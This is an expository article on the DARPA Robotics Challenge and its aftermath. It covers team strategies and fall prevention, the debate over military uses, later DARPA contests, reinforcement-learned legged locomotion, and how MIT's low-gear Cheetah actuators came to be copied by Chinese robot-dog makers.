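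Small surprises caused large problems. KAIST had trouble with a drill bit slightly longer than the one it had practised with. One Japanese robot misjudged the ground by 4 centimetres and fell as it came off the rough terrain. A software bug helped topple IHMC's robot on the stairs, despite extensive testing. DARPA had planned to vary the details of the tasks so that teams would not tune their robots to one course, but teams knew most of the objects in advance, and most teams wrote a single plan per task.

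Knight (2015), in *Why Robots and Humans Struggled with DARPA's Challenge*, also attributed the fumbles to the interfaces between people and robots. Norton, Ober and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of human–robot interaction at the DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals*, recorded task attempts, times and critical incidents and correlated them with each team's methods. Teams tended to do better when they balanced the work between operator and robot and when they combined several kinds of sensor data, shown from different points of view. This is a correlation among a small number of teams, but it fits the teams' own reports.

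The contest fell short of one of DARPA's central goals, robots that non-experts could control. Atkeson and colleagues wrote that only operators with months of practice could supervise the robots of 2015, and that even these operators made errors. Weeks of training had been too long at Fukushima.

### "No falls, no resets"

WPI-CMU was the only team to attempt every task on both days, score points, and finish without a fall or a reset. It scored 14 of 16 possible points. *No Falls, No Resets*, by Atkeson, Babu and colleagues, describes a plan to move slowly enough to make a fall unlikely, finish within the hour, and have software stop the robot before a mistake caused a fall. The team's Atlas took a 40-centimetre step every four seconds, or 0.1 metres per second, though it could walk reliably at four times that speed. The slow steps gave the operators time to pause it at any point.

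The stopping software relied on a quantity called the capture point. This is the spot on the ground where a moving robot would have to plant its support to come to rest. If the spot lies well inside the area that the feet enclose, the robot can stop where it stands. If the spot leaves that area, the robot must step or fall. The team added a correction for outside forces, since a robot that leans on a drill or catches on a door frame may push itself over while it is hardly moving:

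corrected capture point = c + v√(z/g) + Fz/(mg)

Here c is the position of the centre of mass projected onto the ground, v is its speed, z is its height, g is gravitational acceleration, F is the estimated horizontal force on the robot and m is the robot's mass. The middle term resembles Raibert's rule for hopping machines, which also places the foot farther ahead when the body moves faster.

DARPA expected Atlas to have a mass of 150 kilograms. If a robot of that mass, with its centre of mass 1 metre up (an illustrative height), drifts at 0.1 metres per second, the middle term moves the point by about 3 centimetres. If a stuck tool pushes on it with 60 newtons, roughly the weight of a 6-kilogram object, the last term moves the point another 4 centimetres. A warning based only on the position of the centre of mass would detect almost nothing until the robot was already tipping.

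When the corrected point left a safe zone between the feet, the software froze the arms and kept the balance control running. On the second day, the robot's right forearm failed as it began to cut the wall, and the limp arm wedged the drill into the panel and pushed the robot backwards. The software froze the motion, and an operator brought the robot back upright. On the first day, the operators themselves had noticed a bad step that left a foot straddling two concrete blocks. They stopped the robot and worked out how to get it off the blocks.

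This caution had drawbacks. The team came seventh and finished its first run about 30 seconds before the time limit. It failed the drill task on both days, once because of a design error in its program and once because of the broken forearm. The team had chosen a two-handed grip on the drill even though its robot rarely had two working forearms, and the researchers later called that choice a huge mistake.

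IHMC, which also used an Atlas, drew nearly the opposite lesson. It found that the robot walked faster and fell less often once the operators stopped treating every fall as fatal, because the operators were less tense. IHMC also had a safety stop, which beeped when the capture point was off by about 2 centimetres and halted the arms at 4. The robot fell twice on the first day, Boston Dynamics repaired it overnight, and it completed all eight tasks on the second day. This approach scored better in a contest with repair crews, but WPI-CMU's record would matter more in a contaminated building, where nobody can fetch the robot.

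Atkeson and colleagues thought that, of the robots that tried every task, only CHIMP and their own would have been useful in a real emergency without human rescuers. They added that none of the robots, including theirs, could have coped with Fukushima.

### Was it a failure?

Within a month of the final, Popular Science published *The DARPA Robotics Challenge Was A Bust*, by the journalist Erik Sofge. It described IHMC's robot lurching through a victory lap on its damaged hip and then shutting down without warning. Although the title called the contest a bust, the subtitle asked DARPA to hold another, "With Even More Pratfalls", which suggests that Sofge objected to how early the field was being asked to stop.

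The replies disputed how success should be measured. Robohub's *Don't be fooled by robots falling down at DARPA Robotics Challenge* pointed out that robots were seldom filmed falling in 2013 because safety lines held them up, and that operators had controlled far more of the work that year. It conceded that the robots still relied heavily on remote operation in 2015. Robohub's *DARPA Robotics Challenge leaves brilliant PR legacy* (2015) credited the agency with advancing the science of robotics and the public image of robots. Atkeson and colleagues noted that driverless cars had needed three DARPA contests and expected robots to improve dramatically with further rounds, but DARPA replied that it had never planned any.

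Robots improved between the physical rounds of 2013 and 2015, but the gains are hard to measure. In 2015, teams had a quarter of the time and their robots worked without cords or safety lines, yet KAIST went from 8 of 32 points to a perfect score. The 2015 course also dropped the ladder and fire hose, added stairs, and let robots choose between debris and blocks, so the two years' scores are not directly comparable. Pratt's target for the final was the competence of a two-year-old, able to follow an order such as "close the valve". The best robots came close to that on a course they had rehearsed.

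Atkeson and colleagues criticized their own discipline more harshly than the contest. They wrote that laboratories had produced many convincing videos, but most robots, including old and well-tested designs, did badly in a test that the researchers did not control. They also noted that no robot had held a stair railing or steadied itself against a wall, though even drunk people do so. A laboratory demonstration would not have produced that evidence. "Bust" fairly describes the robots as rescue equipment in 2015, but the contest was useful as a test.

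### What the contest left behind

The simulator was the easiest part of the program to share, because anyone could use the code. DARPA paid the Open Source Robotics Foundation, a non-profit organisation, to extend Gazebo, an existing program that models a robot, its sensors and its surroundings with realistic physics. A team could send the simulated robot the same commands as the real one. DARPA hoped Gazebo would let small companies test robot designs before building them, as the circuit simulator SPICE had done for microchips. It also wanted contributors throughout the world. An open simulator lowers the cost of entry for foreign companies and army laboratories as well as for small American companies.

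Boston Dynamics carried out all repairs on Atlas, and the teams built their own walking and arm control on top of the company's joint controllers. The WPI-CMU robot ran for hours or at most days between failures. Because of its 480-volt supply, its operators could not touch it without two emergency stops and rubber gloves. The teams learned a great deal about a machine that few people could have afforded, but the knowledge of how to build one stayed with the company.

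DARPA's contest drew groups from the United States, Japan, Germany, Italy, South Korea and Hong Kong. A team from mainland China, Intelligent Pioneer, qualified for the Finals but does not appear in the standings. Many groups published their control methods in journals, along with frank accounts of their mistakes. Defense One reported that Lockheed Martin was the only large corporation to enter, and suggested that the Korean victory might spur American defence contractors that had been slow to take up robotics. Atkeson and colleagues saw students leaving for driverless-car companies, which were hiring anyone with experience in perception and autonomy.

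### Rescue robots or future soldiers

Debate over the contest's military implications began before the final. Illah Nourbakhsh, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon, argued that a robot able to use tools can use a rifle. Peter Singer, a strategist at the New America Foundation, told Defense One that the D in DARPA "stands for defense" and that the agency's job was to support military activities. The organisers answered that the robots were for humanitarian purposes, that the course represented a disaster zone, and that machines with the dexterity of an unsteady one-year-old were harmless.

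Nourbakhsh's claim is strongest on the wall-cutting task. The robot had to find a drill, pick it up, turn it until the switch was within reach, press the switch, and hold the tool against a surface with a steady force. Firing a rifle also requires gripping an object made for human hands and pressing a trigger. DARPA wanted this ability to be general, since it asked for robots that could use whatever tools were available at a site.

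None of the tasks required a robot to track a moving target or act within a second or two, as a soldier with a rifle must. The robots struggled with a longer drill bit, and their operators might wait 30 seconds for a clear picture, so the robots could not have aimed at a moving person. A simpler way to arm a robot is to bolt the weapon to its body, which requires no fingers. Of the skills the contest tested, the manual skill that worried Nourbakhsh was therefore the one an armed robot could most easily do without. Mobility, supervised control and operation over a broken communications link were more useful.

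Some of the tasks had military uses that don't involve shooting. A robot that can drive an ordinary vehicle, enter a building and handle tools could carry supplies or deal with a bomb. Alexander Leonessa, a mechanical engineer at Virginia Tech, suggested to Defense One that robots might help much sooner with buried land mines, but said he had no interest in developing robots for military objectives.

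Singer's point about the agency is correct. The law required a contest with potential military application, and DARPA's review criteria included US military superiority. At the Trials, DARPA exhibited LS3 and WildCat, a galloping quadruped, beside the rescue robots. But the same mission covers everything DARPA funds, including the internet's predecessor, so it is not evidence that this particular course trained robots for war. Defense One suggested a closer link, writing that most finalists had qualified on a course resembling parts of Iraq and Afghanistan. The Trials, held at a racetrack, consisted of tasks involving a ladder, valves, doors, a fire hose and similar items, which DARPA had chosen after talking to first responders. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, called the terrain of the final benign because it was flat, had few obstacles and was well known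 in advance.

The organisers were right about the robots of 2015, most of which could not stay on their feet for an hour. But an argument based on the robots' weakness would eventually stop applying, because the purpose of the programme was to remove that weakness. After the Trials, Pratt's first goal for the next round was for robots to stop falling and to survive any falls they did have, which would help an army as much as a fire brigade.

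Officials conceded part of this in a Washington Post report quoted by Roll Call, saying that as the technology advanced, such robots might help the elderly, work in factories, or even serve as soldiers. Pratt had written much the same in 2013 and had pointed to the defence department's November 2012 directive regulating autonomy in weapons. By then the two sides agreed on what the technology might eventually do, but they still differed on how much a humanitarian purpose should reassure anyone and how soon the question would matter. Defense One reported estimates that robots like Atlas and CHIMP were more than a decade away from real action. Eleven years later, the Army awarded a humanoid prize to IHMC, the runner-up at Pomona, for what was still a prototype.

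## DARPA's later contests and what became of the 2015 teams

After the 2015 final, Jerry Pratt, who led IHMC's team, said this was the century of the humanoid robot and the contest would make the robot's decade come "maybe one decade sooner", according to *Robots from South Korea, U.S. Win DARPA Finals* (2015). By December 2026, several of the 2015 teams had taken their robots or skills into civilian and military work.

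| Entrant or supplier | Later firm, robot or team | Civilian use | Military use |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCHAFT (led the 2013 Trials, then withdrew) | Google subsidiary, closed in 2018 | Planned a product, never sold one | None known |
| Boston Dynamics (built Atlas) | Spot; an electric Atlas | Factories, energy plants, police | Bomb disposal, site security |
| KAIST (1st) | Rainbow Robotics | Factory robot arms | Four-legged robot for South Korean army trials |
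| IHMC (2nd) | Nadia, Alex | Disaster response | US Army humanoid prize, 2026 |
| Carnegie Mellon's Tartan Rescue (3rd) | Team Explorer, Team Chiron | Underground search, triage | DARPA contests only |
| University of Bonn's NimbRo (4th) | Remote-presence robot that won the ANA Avatar XPRIZE, a private contest, in 2022 | Remote presence | None known |
| NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (5th, with RoboSimian) and MIT (6th) | Team CoSTAR | Underground search | DARPA contests only |

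These are mostly institutions, and a university that entered two contests may have sent different people to each. Individuals also moved between teams. Maurice Fallon, who led the perception work on MIT's Atlas, later joined the team that won DARPA's next big robot contest. Gill Pratt left DARPA to run Toyota's research institute.

### SCHAFT

SCHAFT's founders came from a robotics laboratory at the University of Tokyo, which did not allow military research. DARPA funding counted as military even though the task was disaster rescue, so in 2012 the engineers left the university and set up a company to accept the funding. Japanese investors turned them down, and Google bought the company in late 2013.

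The university's rule prevented DARPA from funding research on its campus, but the research continued elsewhere. The robot that won the Trials was 148 centimetres tall, weighed 95 kilograms, and drew on work the founders had done at the university.

SCHAFT then became an entirely civilian company. No army or fire brigade ever used the rescue robot it had developed with military research money. The company showed a new two-legged robot in Tokyo in 2016 but never brought one to market. In 2017 Google's parent company, Alphabet, agreed to sell SCHAFT and Boston Dynamics to the Japanese technology investor SoftBank. The SCHAFT part of the sale fell through, and Alphabet closed SCHAFT the next year.

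### Boston Dynamics under three owners

When Google bought Boston Dynamics, it said it would honour the company's existing military contracts but did not plan to become a military contractor. SoftBank took over in 2017. Boston Dynamics began leasing Spot to customers in 2019 and put it on general sale in the United States in 2020. The South Korean carmaker Hyundai bought 80 percent of the company in 2021, at a valuation of $1.1 billion.

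None of Boston Dynamics' three owners was a defence firm, but government customers remained important. The company's chief legal officer described them to a House subcommittee on June 30, 2026, in *Testimony of Jason Fiorillo* (Fiorillo, 2026). Police departments use the robots, and one was shot during police work. The Department of Homeland Security, federal law enforcement, and US and allied military agencies use them to investigate and neutralise improvised bombs, guard valuable sites, and enter confined or possibly toxic spaces. The Dutch defence ministry has a contract for Spot.

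None of those jobs involves a weapon, but Fiorillo called advanced mobile robots dual-use and said that a machine built to cross difficult ground "will eventually be useful in the battlefield". He had a commercial reason to stress the robots' military value, since he was asking Congress to make government agencies early buyers of American robots and to restrict some foreign ones. The named uses and the Dutch contract are stronger evidence than his forecast.

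Other companies also turn Spot into specialised equipment. In October 2026, Homeland Security described a field test in El Paso, Texas, of a robot that the firm RADēCO built on Spot, with cameras, a manipulation arm and room for environmental sensors (release carried in Newsroom America, *DHS Tests Robot Dog and Wireless Networks to Extend First Responders' Reach*, 2026). The department wanted to know whether bomb technicians and tactical teams could use it to look into a building from a distance, and soldiers clearing buildings have a similar need.

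### KAIST and Rainbow Robotics

At the press conference in Pomona, KAIST's team leader, Jun-Ho Oh, said that the university's spin-off company Rainbow had built the winning robot's hardware. He added that first prize did not make it the best robot in the world. Oh had founded Rainbow in 2011, a year before DARPA announced the contest. The company went on to sell robot arms that work beside people in factories, and Samsung became its largest shareholder at the end of 2024.

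Rainbow's military work has been limited to development and a trial, short of a large purchase. In 2024 South Korea's arms procurement agency announced that Rainbow and Hyundai Rotem, a maker of tanks and trains, had developed a four-legged robot for counterterrorism and reconnaissance, and that the army would try it out for several months. The robot has little in common with the 2015 winner, a humanoid that knelt to roll on wheels. Rainbow brought its experience to military work, but there is no sign that it reused the rescue robot's design. Hyundai Rotem belongs to the same group as Boston Dynamics, so the Hyundai group has a stake in the military use of two robot dogs.

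### Did the contest cause the later military work?

People and firms that built rescue robots for DARPA later supplied or developed robots for armed forces. This doesn't show that the contest was the reason, because most of them were already moving toward military work.

Boston Dynamics had received military funding for a decade before 2012, and the $42 million it received for LS3 was almost four times its initial contract for Atlas. IHMC had worked on LittleDog, and Jerry Pratt had earned his doctorate under Gill Pratt at Raibert's old Leg Laboratory. DARPA picked strong applicants, and strong robotics groups tend to win defence contracts even without a contest.

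Google bought SCHAFT before the Trials, so the company's victory there can't have attracted Google, although DARPA's earlier decision to fund it might have. KAIST won the final without DARPA's money, so that money can't explain what Rainbow did next. The publicity might, but Samsung invested in Rainbow years later, when many firms wanted humanoids.

Bonn's team is a counterexample. It matched MIT's score in less time at the same contest, yet has no known military product. A proper test would compare the later defence contracts of the entrants with those of similar laboratories that applied in 2012 and narrowly missed out. Without that comparison, Jerry Pratt's "one decade sooner" remains an informed guess by a participant.

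The advantage of contest experience may also be shrinking. Fiorillo told Congress that AI now lets companies do in 30 months the robot building and programming that once took 30 years. He was warning about Chinese competitors, but the same reasoning applies to any newcomer that did not compete at Pomona.

### The Subterranean Challenge

DARPA openly named combat as one purpose of its next robot contest, the Subterranean Challenge, which ran from 2018 to 2021. Teams had to explore tunnels, underground city structures and caves quickly enough to help in combat operations or disaster response. Underground, neither soldiers nor rescuers know the layout or can use satellite navigation, and rock and concrete block their radio signals.

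Teams had to find and report the locations of objects DARPA had hidden, such as backpacks, mobile phones and heated dummies that stood in for survivors. A team earned one point for each object if it identified the type correctly and reported a position within 5 metres of the true one. Each team had a limited number of reports, which discouraged guessing. Only one person could command the robots during a run.

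Under the 5-metre rule, a robot that mapped badly would score nothing, however well it walked. A robot underground works out its position by adding up its own movements and matching laser scans, so small errors accumulate. After 500 metres, an error of 1 percent uses up the whole allowance.

Several groups from 2015 returned for DARPA's Subterranean Challenge. Carnegie Mellon and Oregon State University formed Team Explorer, which outscored ten competitors in the first scored event in August 2019 (Spice, 2019, *CMU, OSU team wins first event in DARPA Subterranean Challenge*). In the next event, held in an underground urban setting, Team CoSTAR scored 16 points and beat nine other teams. According to The Robot Report, its members included NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, MIT and KAIST, all of which had fielded robots at Pomona.

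Neither team won the final, which took place in September 2021 in a former limestone mine in Louisville, Kentucky. In the deciding run, each team had an hour to find 40 items on a course that combined all three kinds of terrain. CERBERUS and a team from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, each found 23, and CERBERUS won because it had scored its last point earlier. It received $2 million, and Team Dynamo won $750,000 in a parallel contest in simulation, according to Robotics 24/7's *Team CERBERUS and Team Dynamo Win DARPA Subterranean Challenge Final Event*.

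CERBERUS was a group of universities and companies that included ETH Zurich, the University of Oxford and Sierra Nevada Corporation, a US defence contractor. It sent in four ANYmals, four-legged industrial inspection robots made by an ETH Zurich spin-off, and also had flying and wheeled machines.

Four-legged robots could handle the stairs, rails and loose rock of all three settings, so a team did not need a different machine for each. They could carry laser scanners and a computer for the length of a run, whereas a small drone's battery lasts minutes. By 2020 a team could also buy a robot dog that already walked well and spend its time on mapping and search.

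The Australian team from CSIRO tied by finding as many items with large tracked robots, two Spots and drones, which is a reason not to credit the result to legs alone. Teams scored points by finding and locating objects, so software for exploration and mapping mattered at least as much as how the robots moved.

### How ANYmal learned to walk in simulation

Raibert's hopping machines followed a short rule that engineers had worked out by hand. ETH Zurich's researchers, among them Takahiro Miki, instead trained a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, by letting simulated robots practise. Training went roughly as follows:

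1. *Model the motors.* A simulator that assumes perfect motors produces a controller that fails on real ones. The researchers recorded how ANYmal's real motors responded to commands and trained a small network to reproduce those responses, delays and friction included.
2. *Vary the world.* They generated rough ground, steps and slopes at random, and changed the robot's weight and the slipperiness of the ground. They also pushed the simulated robots. A controller that copes with thousands of slightly different worlds has a better chance in the real one.
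3. *Train a teacher.* In a method called reinforcement learning, a network tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself to earn more. The reward rose when the robot moved at the commanded speed and fell when it wasted effort or moved jerkily. The teacher had information that no real robot has, such as the exact shape of the ground and the friction under each foot.
4. *Raise the difficulty.* The terrain became harder as the robots improved, so that they neither failed all the time nor learned nothing new.
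5. *Train a student.* A separate network learned to copy the teacher using only what the real robot can sense: its joints, its body's motion and an imperfect map of the ground nearby. The researchers deliberately corrupted the map with noise, shifts and gaps.
6. *Transfer it.* They copied the student to the real ANYmal and ran it without further training.

The student's goal in step 5 was to make this quantity as small as possible:

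error = |a_s − a_t|² + w|h_s − h_t|²

Here a_s and a_t are the student's and teacher's actions in the same situation. The term h_t is the information only the teacher has, such as the true height of the ground, h_s is the student's estimate of it, and w sets how much the estimate counts. The first part trains the student to move like the teacher, and the second trains it to infer what the ground is like from recent steps.

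That second part solves a problem that had limited robots with cameras and laser scanners. A laser scanner registers deep snow as solid ground. If a robot relies completely on its map, it steps on a surface that isn't there, and if it ignores the map, it has to feel its way up every staircase. The student learned how much to rely on the map from moment to moment. When a foot sinks below the mapped surface, the controller relies more on measurements from its joints until they match the map again.

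The engineers gave the network a basic stepping rhythm, which it could speed up, slow down or reshape for each leg. ANYmal finished an hour-long Alpine hike in about the time recommended for people. In the deciding run in Louisville, the four ANYmals covered more than 1.7 kilometres between them without a fall.

Six years earlier, most of the humanoids at Pomona had fallen on a course less than a hundred metres long. The comparison favours ANYmal, which has four feet, a low body and no drill to hold, but the steadiest Atlas had taken only one step every four seconds to stay upright. The improvement came largely from outside the 2015 teams, since ETH Zurich had no robot at Pomona.

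### The Triage Challenge

In DARPA's Triage Challenge, held from November 2023 to November 2026, drones and ground robots searched for volunteers and dummies with simulated injuries. Triage means deciding which casualties need care first. Mobility was no longer the focus. DARPA's *Systems Competition*, its page on the 2025 event, explains that the agency expected widely available outdoor robots to manage the terrain.

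The robots had to identify injuries from a distance. They could not touch casualties or clear rubble, and ground robots had to stay at least 2 metres away. They looked for severe bleeding and breathing trouble, and estimated heart and breathing rates. Teams combined cameras, infrared sensors and radar, and some had the robot speak to casualties and used a language model to interpret the replies (Pamplin, 2026, *DARPA Triage Challenge*).

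DARPA also measured autonomy more strictly than it had in 2015. Software had to do all of the medical assessment, and teams could not mark a casualty in an image. For navigation, officials counted any time a team member spent within four feet of the control computer's table as remote control. To qualify for the main event, teams had to operate autonomously for at least 60 percent of each run in three of the component tests.

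In that event, robots entered first and medics followed ten minutes later, using a phone application that showed them whom to treat. DARPA's *Systems Competition Rules* (2026) give the score as:

score = 100 × (0.20 L/N + 0.25 S₁ + 0.25 S₂ + 0.15 E + 0.15 B)

L is the number of urgent casualties whom medics treated in time, out of N who would otherwise die during the run. S₁ and S₂ measure how quickly and accurately the machines found and sorted people. E measures the order of evacuation, and B is the share of seats on the first evacuation vehicles that went to the right people.

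DARPA's awards page describes the grand prize as going to the team with the most lives saved, but the scoring formula gave more weight to the robots' speed and autonomy than to the number of people treated. A team whose medics reached eight of ten dying casualties instead of four would gain 8 points in the formula's first term, while a team that kept its robots autonomous for 60 percent of the run earned a bonus of 15.

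RoboScout, the University of Maryland's team, won the $1.5 million grand prize in November 2026 at Disaster City, a training site in Texas. Violante reports that the team used custom-built drones and three Spots. The scenario was a tornado that had struck an open-air market, leaving 54 casualties, some of them in collapsed buildings, basements and cars. DARPA's *Three Years, Three Events* records that the team came third in 2024 and second in 2025.

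DART, the team that had won both earlier events, took second place and $500,000. Battelle (2025), the research organisation behind DART, describes it as a system based on aerial sensing. DART also won three of the four component tests (finding casualties, rapid triage and trauma assessment), and RoboScout won the fourth, for vital signs. The championship was a single run between two teams whose software and medics also differed, so it is weak evidence that robot dogs made the difference once casualties were indoors. DARPA had barred ground robots made in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, so the choice of Spot was partly a result of the rules.

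The contest had an explicit military purpose throughout. Pamplin, the retired Army colonel who ran it, presented poor triage in mass-casualty incidents as a Defense Department problem. The 2025 courses simulated a night ambush and the crash of a C-130 military transport plane, while the 2026 tornado was a civilian disaster. DARPA said that the winners' technologies would save lives "on and off the battlefield". *UMD Researchers Developing Life-Saving Robots, AI* (Parry, 2025), written for the University of Maryland, described RoboScout as a way to survey injuries at scenes of disaster or violence, and the robot does the same job in military and civilian settings.

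Finding people is the ability most open to other military use. A system that detects a person by body heat, shape or breathing, in smoke or in the dark, could also search for someone who is hiding. The rules limited this overlap, because robots scored by recognising injuries at close range, often by talking to the casualty. A machine built to find an enemy would need to work from much farther away and without being heard.

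## How US-funded research reached Chinese robot dogs

DARPA barred Chinese-made ground robots from its Triage Challenge while a Chinese company, Unitree Robotics, was coming to dominate the market for robot dogs. Unitree's cheap models move their legs with a type of actuator (a motor that moves a joint, usually with gears and control electronics) that American universities developed largely with military money. DARPA, the US Army and the US Air Force provided that money through ordinary research contracts and agreements, not prizes, and the researchers published their results.

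### The MIT Cheetah

Factory robots use small, fast motors with gearboxes that trade most of the speed for force. That suits an arm that repeats the same movement in a known place. A running robot's foot hits the ground several times a second, at moments the software cannot predict exactly, and each shock travels up the leg into the gears.

In the 2010s Sangbae Kim's laboratory at MIT built the Cheetah robots, quadrupeds meant to run and jump. *Proprioceptive Actuator Design in the MIT Cheetah*, by Wensing, Wang and colleagues, describes the new actuators the laboratory designed for them. DARPA sponsored the research. The engineers combined a strong, wide motor with a single stage of gears, at a ratio of 5.8:1, and a light leg. They mounted both main motors at the hip, so the leg weighed only 850 grams. Roboticists call this a quasi-direct-drive actuator, since direct drive means a motor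 with no gears. Direct drive was impractical for the Cheetah because a motor strong enough to turn its joints without gears would have been about 76 centimetres across and 5 millimetres thick.

The team chose the widest motor that would fit the robot because, for a given weight, a motor's torque, or turning force, grows roughly in proportion to the radius of the gap between its fixed and spinning parts. The second Cheetah's custom motors produced 27 newton-metres per kilogram, three times as much as the catalogue motor in the first. The robot ran at up to 6 metres per second and jumped over obstacles 80 percent as high as its legs were long.

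Before Wensing and colleagues' work, designers of haptic devices, desktop arms that let a user feel virtual objects, had used strong motors with little gearing at low forces. The Cheetah showed that this design also worked for a heavy machine hitting the ground at speed.

### What the gear ratio changes

A gearbox with a ratio of N gives the joint N times the motor's torque and makes it turn N times more slowly. It also makes the motor harder to push around from outside. Suppose the ground shoves the foot and the joint has to accelerate. The rotor, the spinning part of the motor, must accelerate N times as fast, which takes N times the torque. The gearbox then multiplies that torque by N again on the way back to the joint, so what the joint feels is:

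reflected inertia = N² × J

J is the rotor's own inertia, its resistance to changes in rotation. In *A Low Cost Modular Actuator for Dynamic Robots* (2018), Ben Katz, a master's student in Kim's laboratory, gave J as 0.000072 kg·m² for a small actuator. The table uses this value for his 6:1 gearbox and for a hypothetical 100:1 gearbox on the same motor.

| | 6:1 | 100:1 |
|---|---|---|
| Rotor inertia felt at the joint | 0.0026 kg·m² | 0.72 kg·m² |
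| Equivalent weight at the end of a 20-centimetre leg | 65 grams | 18 kilograms |
| Fastest force response that spares the gears in a full-speed collision | 101 hertz | 6 hertz |
| Motor heat while holding the same load | 278 units | 1 unit |

The robot Katz built with these actuators weighed about 9 kilograms. With a 100:1 gearbox, each motor would have resisted a knock as if the leg carried twice the robot's weight at its tip.

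The third row comes from a formula in the thesis for the peak torque on the gear next to the motor:

peak torque = N × J × ω × Ω

Here ω is the joint's speed at the moment of collision and Ω is the leg's natural frequency, which limits how quickly it can change the force on the ground. A stiffer leg responds faster but puts more torque on the gears in a collision. Katz's gear could take 11 newton-metres, and the joint's top speed was 40 radians per second, which allows a natural frequency of 101 hertz at a gear ratio of 6:1. At 100:1, the leg would have to be springy enough to lower that frequency to 6 hertz. One cycle would then take about 165 milliseconds, longer than the roughly 150 milliseconds that the foot of Katz's running robot stays on the ground.

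The comparison exaggerates the difference between real robots, because an engineer who uses a 100:1 gearbox also chooses a smaller motor. Wensing and colleagues modelled an earlier version of HUBO, the humanoid from KAIST. Its rotors had about a ninetieth of the inertia of the Cheetah's, but its 160:1 gearboxes made the inertia at the joint eight times as high. The researchers also scored how well a leg absorbs impact, from 0 for a leg with locked joints to 1 for complete absorption. On average, the Cheetah scored 90 percent as high as a hypothetical Cheetah with springs in its joints, while HUBO scored 52 percent as high as a hypothetical HUBO with springs.

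Springs are the main alternative to the MIT approach. ANYmal, the robot dog on the winning team in DARPA's underground contest, walked well with high gearing and a spring at each joint. But the spring slows the response, and a typical sprung actuator needs up to three position sensors and an expensive precision gearbox, while Katz's actuator needed one sensor and ordinary gears.

Low gearing also lets a robot sense force without a force sensor. When there is little friction or inertia between the motor and the foot, the current in the motor shows how hard the foot is pressing. Wensing and colleagues tested this by having the Cheetah bound over a sensor set into the floor. The forces estimated from the motors were off by an average of 14 to 23 percent vertically and 24 to 34 percent in the direction of travel. These estimates were imprecise but good enough for the robot to run, and they removed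 the need for a foot sensor that could break.

A motor with less gearing runs hotter because it needs more current for the same joint torque, and heat rises with the square of the current. The last row of the table shows the effect. Katz's actuator could deliver 17 newton-metres briefly but only 6.9 continuously. Wensing and colleagues accepted that a slow load-carrier might do better with a higher gear ratio. The Marines wanted LS3 to carry loads, so the design that made robot dogs cheap is not the obvious choice for that job.

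### The Army alliance and legs without gears

From 2010 to 2020 the US Army funded the Robotics Collaborative Technology Alliance, a group of government, university and company researchers. Its members included MIT, the University of Pennsylvania, Boston Dynamics and NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, according to Martina. Its main commercial partner was General Dynamics Land Systems, which makes the Abrams tank.

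One product of the alliance was Minitaur, a small quadruped with two motors per leg and no gears. Kenneally, De and Koditschek built it at Penn, and they credit the alliance and a Canadian grant in *Design Principles for a Family of Direct-Drive Legged Robots* (2016). Legged robots then typically had gear ratios between 20:1 and 300:1. Without gears, the Penn team had to make up the lost torque in other ways.

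The Penn researchers devoted about 40 percent of the robot's weight to its motors, compared with 24 percent in the MIT Cheetah and 10 to 15 percent in more conventional machines. Each leg was a diamond-shaped linkage driven by two motors together. The researchers also ranked motors by how much torque per kilogram each could sustain without overheating. With most catalogue motors, the upper part of the leg could be at most 1.8 times as long as the motor's radius, which was too short to be useful. A motor sold for large drones allowed 4.3 times the radius, enough for a useful leg. They concluded that the limit came from the motors on the market and was not fundamental.

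Kenneally later claimed in the dissertation *Design Of Proprioceptive Legged Robots* that this analysis had caught on among builders of robots with modest gearing. Katz's work partly supports this. His thesis cites the Penn paper, and he chose a motor nearly identical to Minitaur's at less than a third of the price. But he recalled in *The Mini Cheetah Robot* (2019) that he had been thinking about legged robots with cheap hobby motors since his second year as an undergraduate, which was before the Penn paper appeared.

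### Katz's thesis and the Mini Cheetah

The Cheetahs were expensive, and their size made them dangerous. *MIT Cheetah 3* (Bledt et al., 2018) describes the third in the series, which the National Science Foundation and the Air Force's research office funded. It weighed 41 kilograms and needed several people to run an experiment safely. Katz wanted a robot about 60 percent as long, on which students could try risky experiments.

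He kept the actuator cheap by buying parts that others had designed themselves. The motor cost $60 to $90, and the stock gears were small enough to fit in its hollow centre. A single specialised bearing at the output would have raised the parts cost by more than half, so he spread the load over several ordinary bearings that cost a few dollars each. The parts for one actuator cost about $300, and all the hardware for the twelve-motor robot cost less than one actuator of the large Cheetah.

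This design already used Chinese parts. Its motors came out of the drone boom, and Katz wrote under his post *Hello There Mini Cheetah* (2019) that he first bought them on eBay and then directly from iFlight, a Chinese maker of drone parts. An American student could build a cheap robot dog in 2018 because factories abroad were making these motors in huge numbers.

Katz assembled the first Mini Cheetah in March 2018, and MIT announced it a year later. MIT News' *Mini cheetah is the first four-legged robot to do a backflip* reported that the laboratory was building about ten more to lend to other research groups. Katz suggested that one could be thrown through a window to explore a building, a use that would interest police and soldiers as much as firefighters.

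The Mini Cheetah's military funding was less direct than its predecessors'. Katz's acknowledgements name colleagues and friends but no military sponsor. Military money had gone into the earlier Cheetahs whose approach he scaled down, and into the alliance to which MIT belonged. DARPA and the Air Force later supported work by Margolis, Yang and colleagues, who taught a Mini Cheetah to run at speed. Kim's laboratory and the South Korean internet company Naver donated that robot. Naver's research arm also manufactured the Mini Cheetahs, according to KAIST Railab's *Mini Cheetah*.

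Katz wrote in the conclusion of his thesis that "at a fundamental level, very little is novel" about the work. He hoped that documenting the engineering would help the approach spread. The thesis gives part numbers for the gears, and an appendix links to the circuit boards and their software.

### Copies on AliExpress

Katz told Martina that within six months he found Chinese companies selling copies of his actuators on AliExpress, an online marketplace. Copies of the whole robot appeared about six months later. In October 2019, Hackaday's *MIT Mini Cheetah Made and Improved in China* (2019) reported one on sale for about $12,000. A reader who had bought two of the seller's actuators commented that the motor and gearbox were sound but the control electronics were useless.

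Katz later obtained a copy from a Shenzhen firm called Dogotix, took it apart, and described what he found in *Mini Cheetah Clone Teardown* (2022). The feet were squash balls, as on his own robot. The upper leg came in three pieces, a leftover from an earlier project that he had kept only to avoid machining the parts again. The motor board used the same processor, and the main computer and its interface board were nearly unchanged. Features like the three-piece leg are strong evidence of copying, since an engineer working from the published principles would have had no reason to reproduce them.

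The copy also had improvements. Its makers die-cast the leg and motor housings, which makes sense only if they expected to sell it in some quantity. Katz's robot had to start with its legs in a set position because it could not detect how far each joint had turned. The Chinese engineers solved this with a bar magnet and a ring of cheap sensors, a trick Katz admired. They also added protection against excess current.

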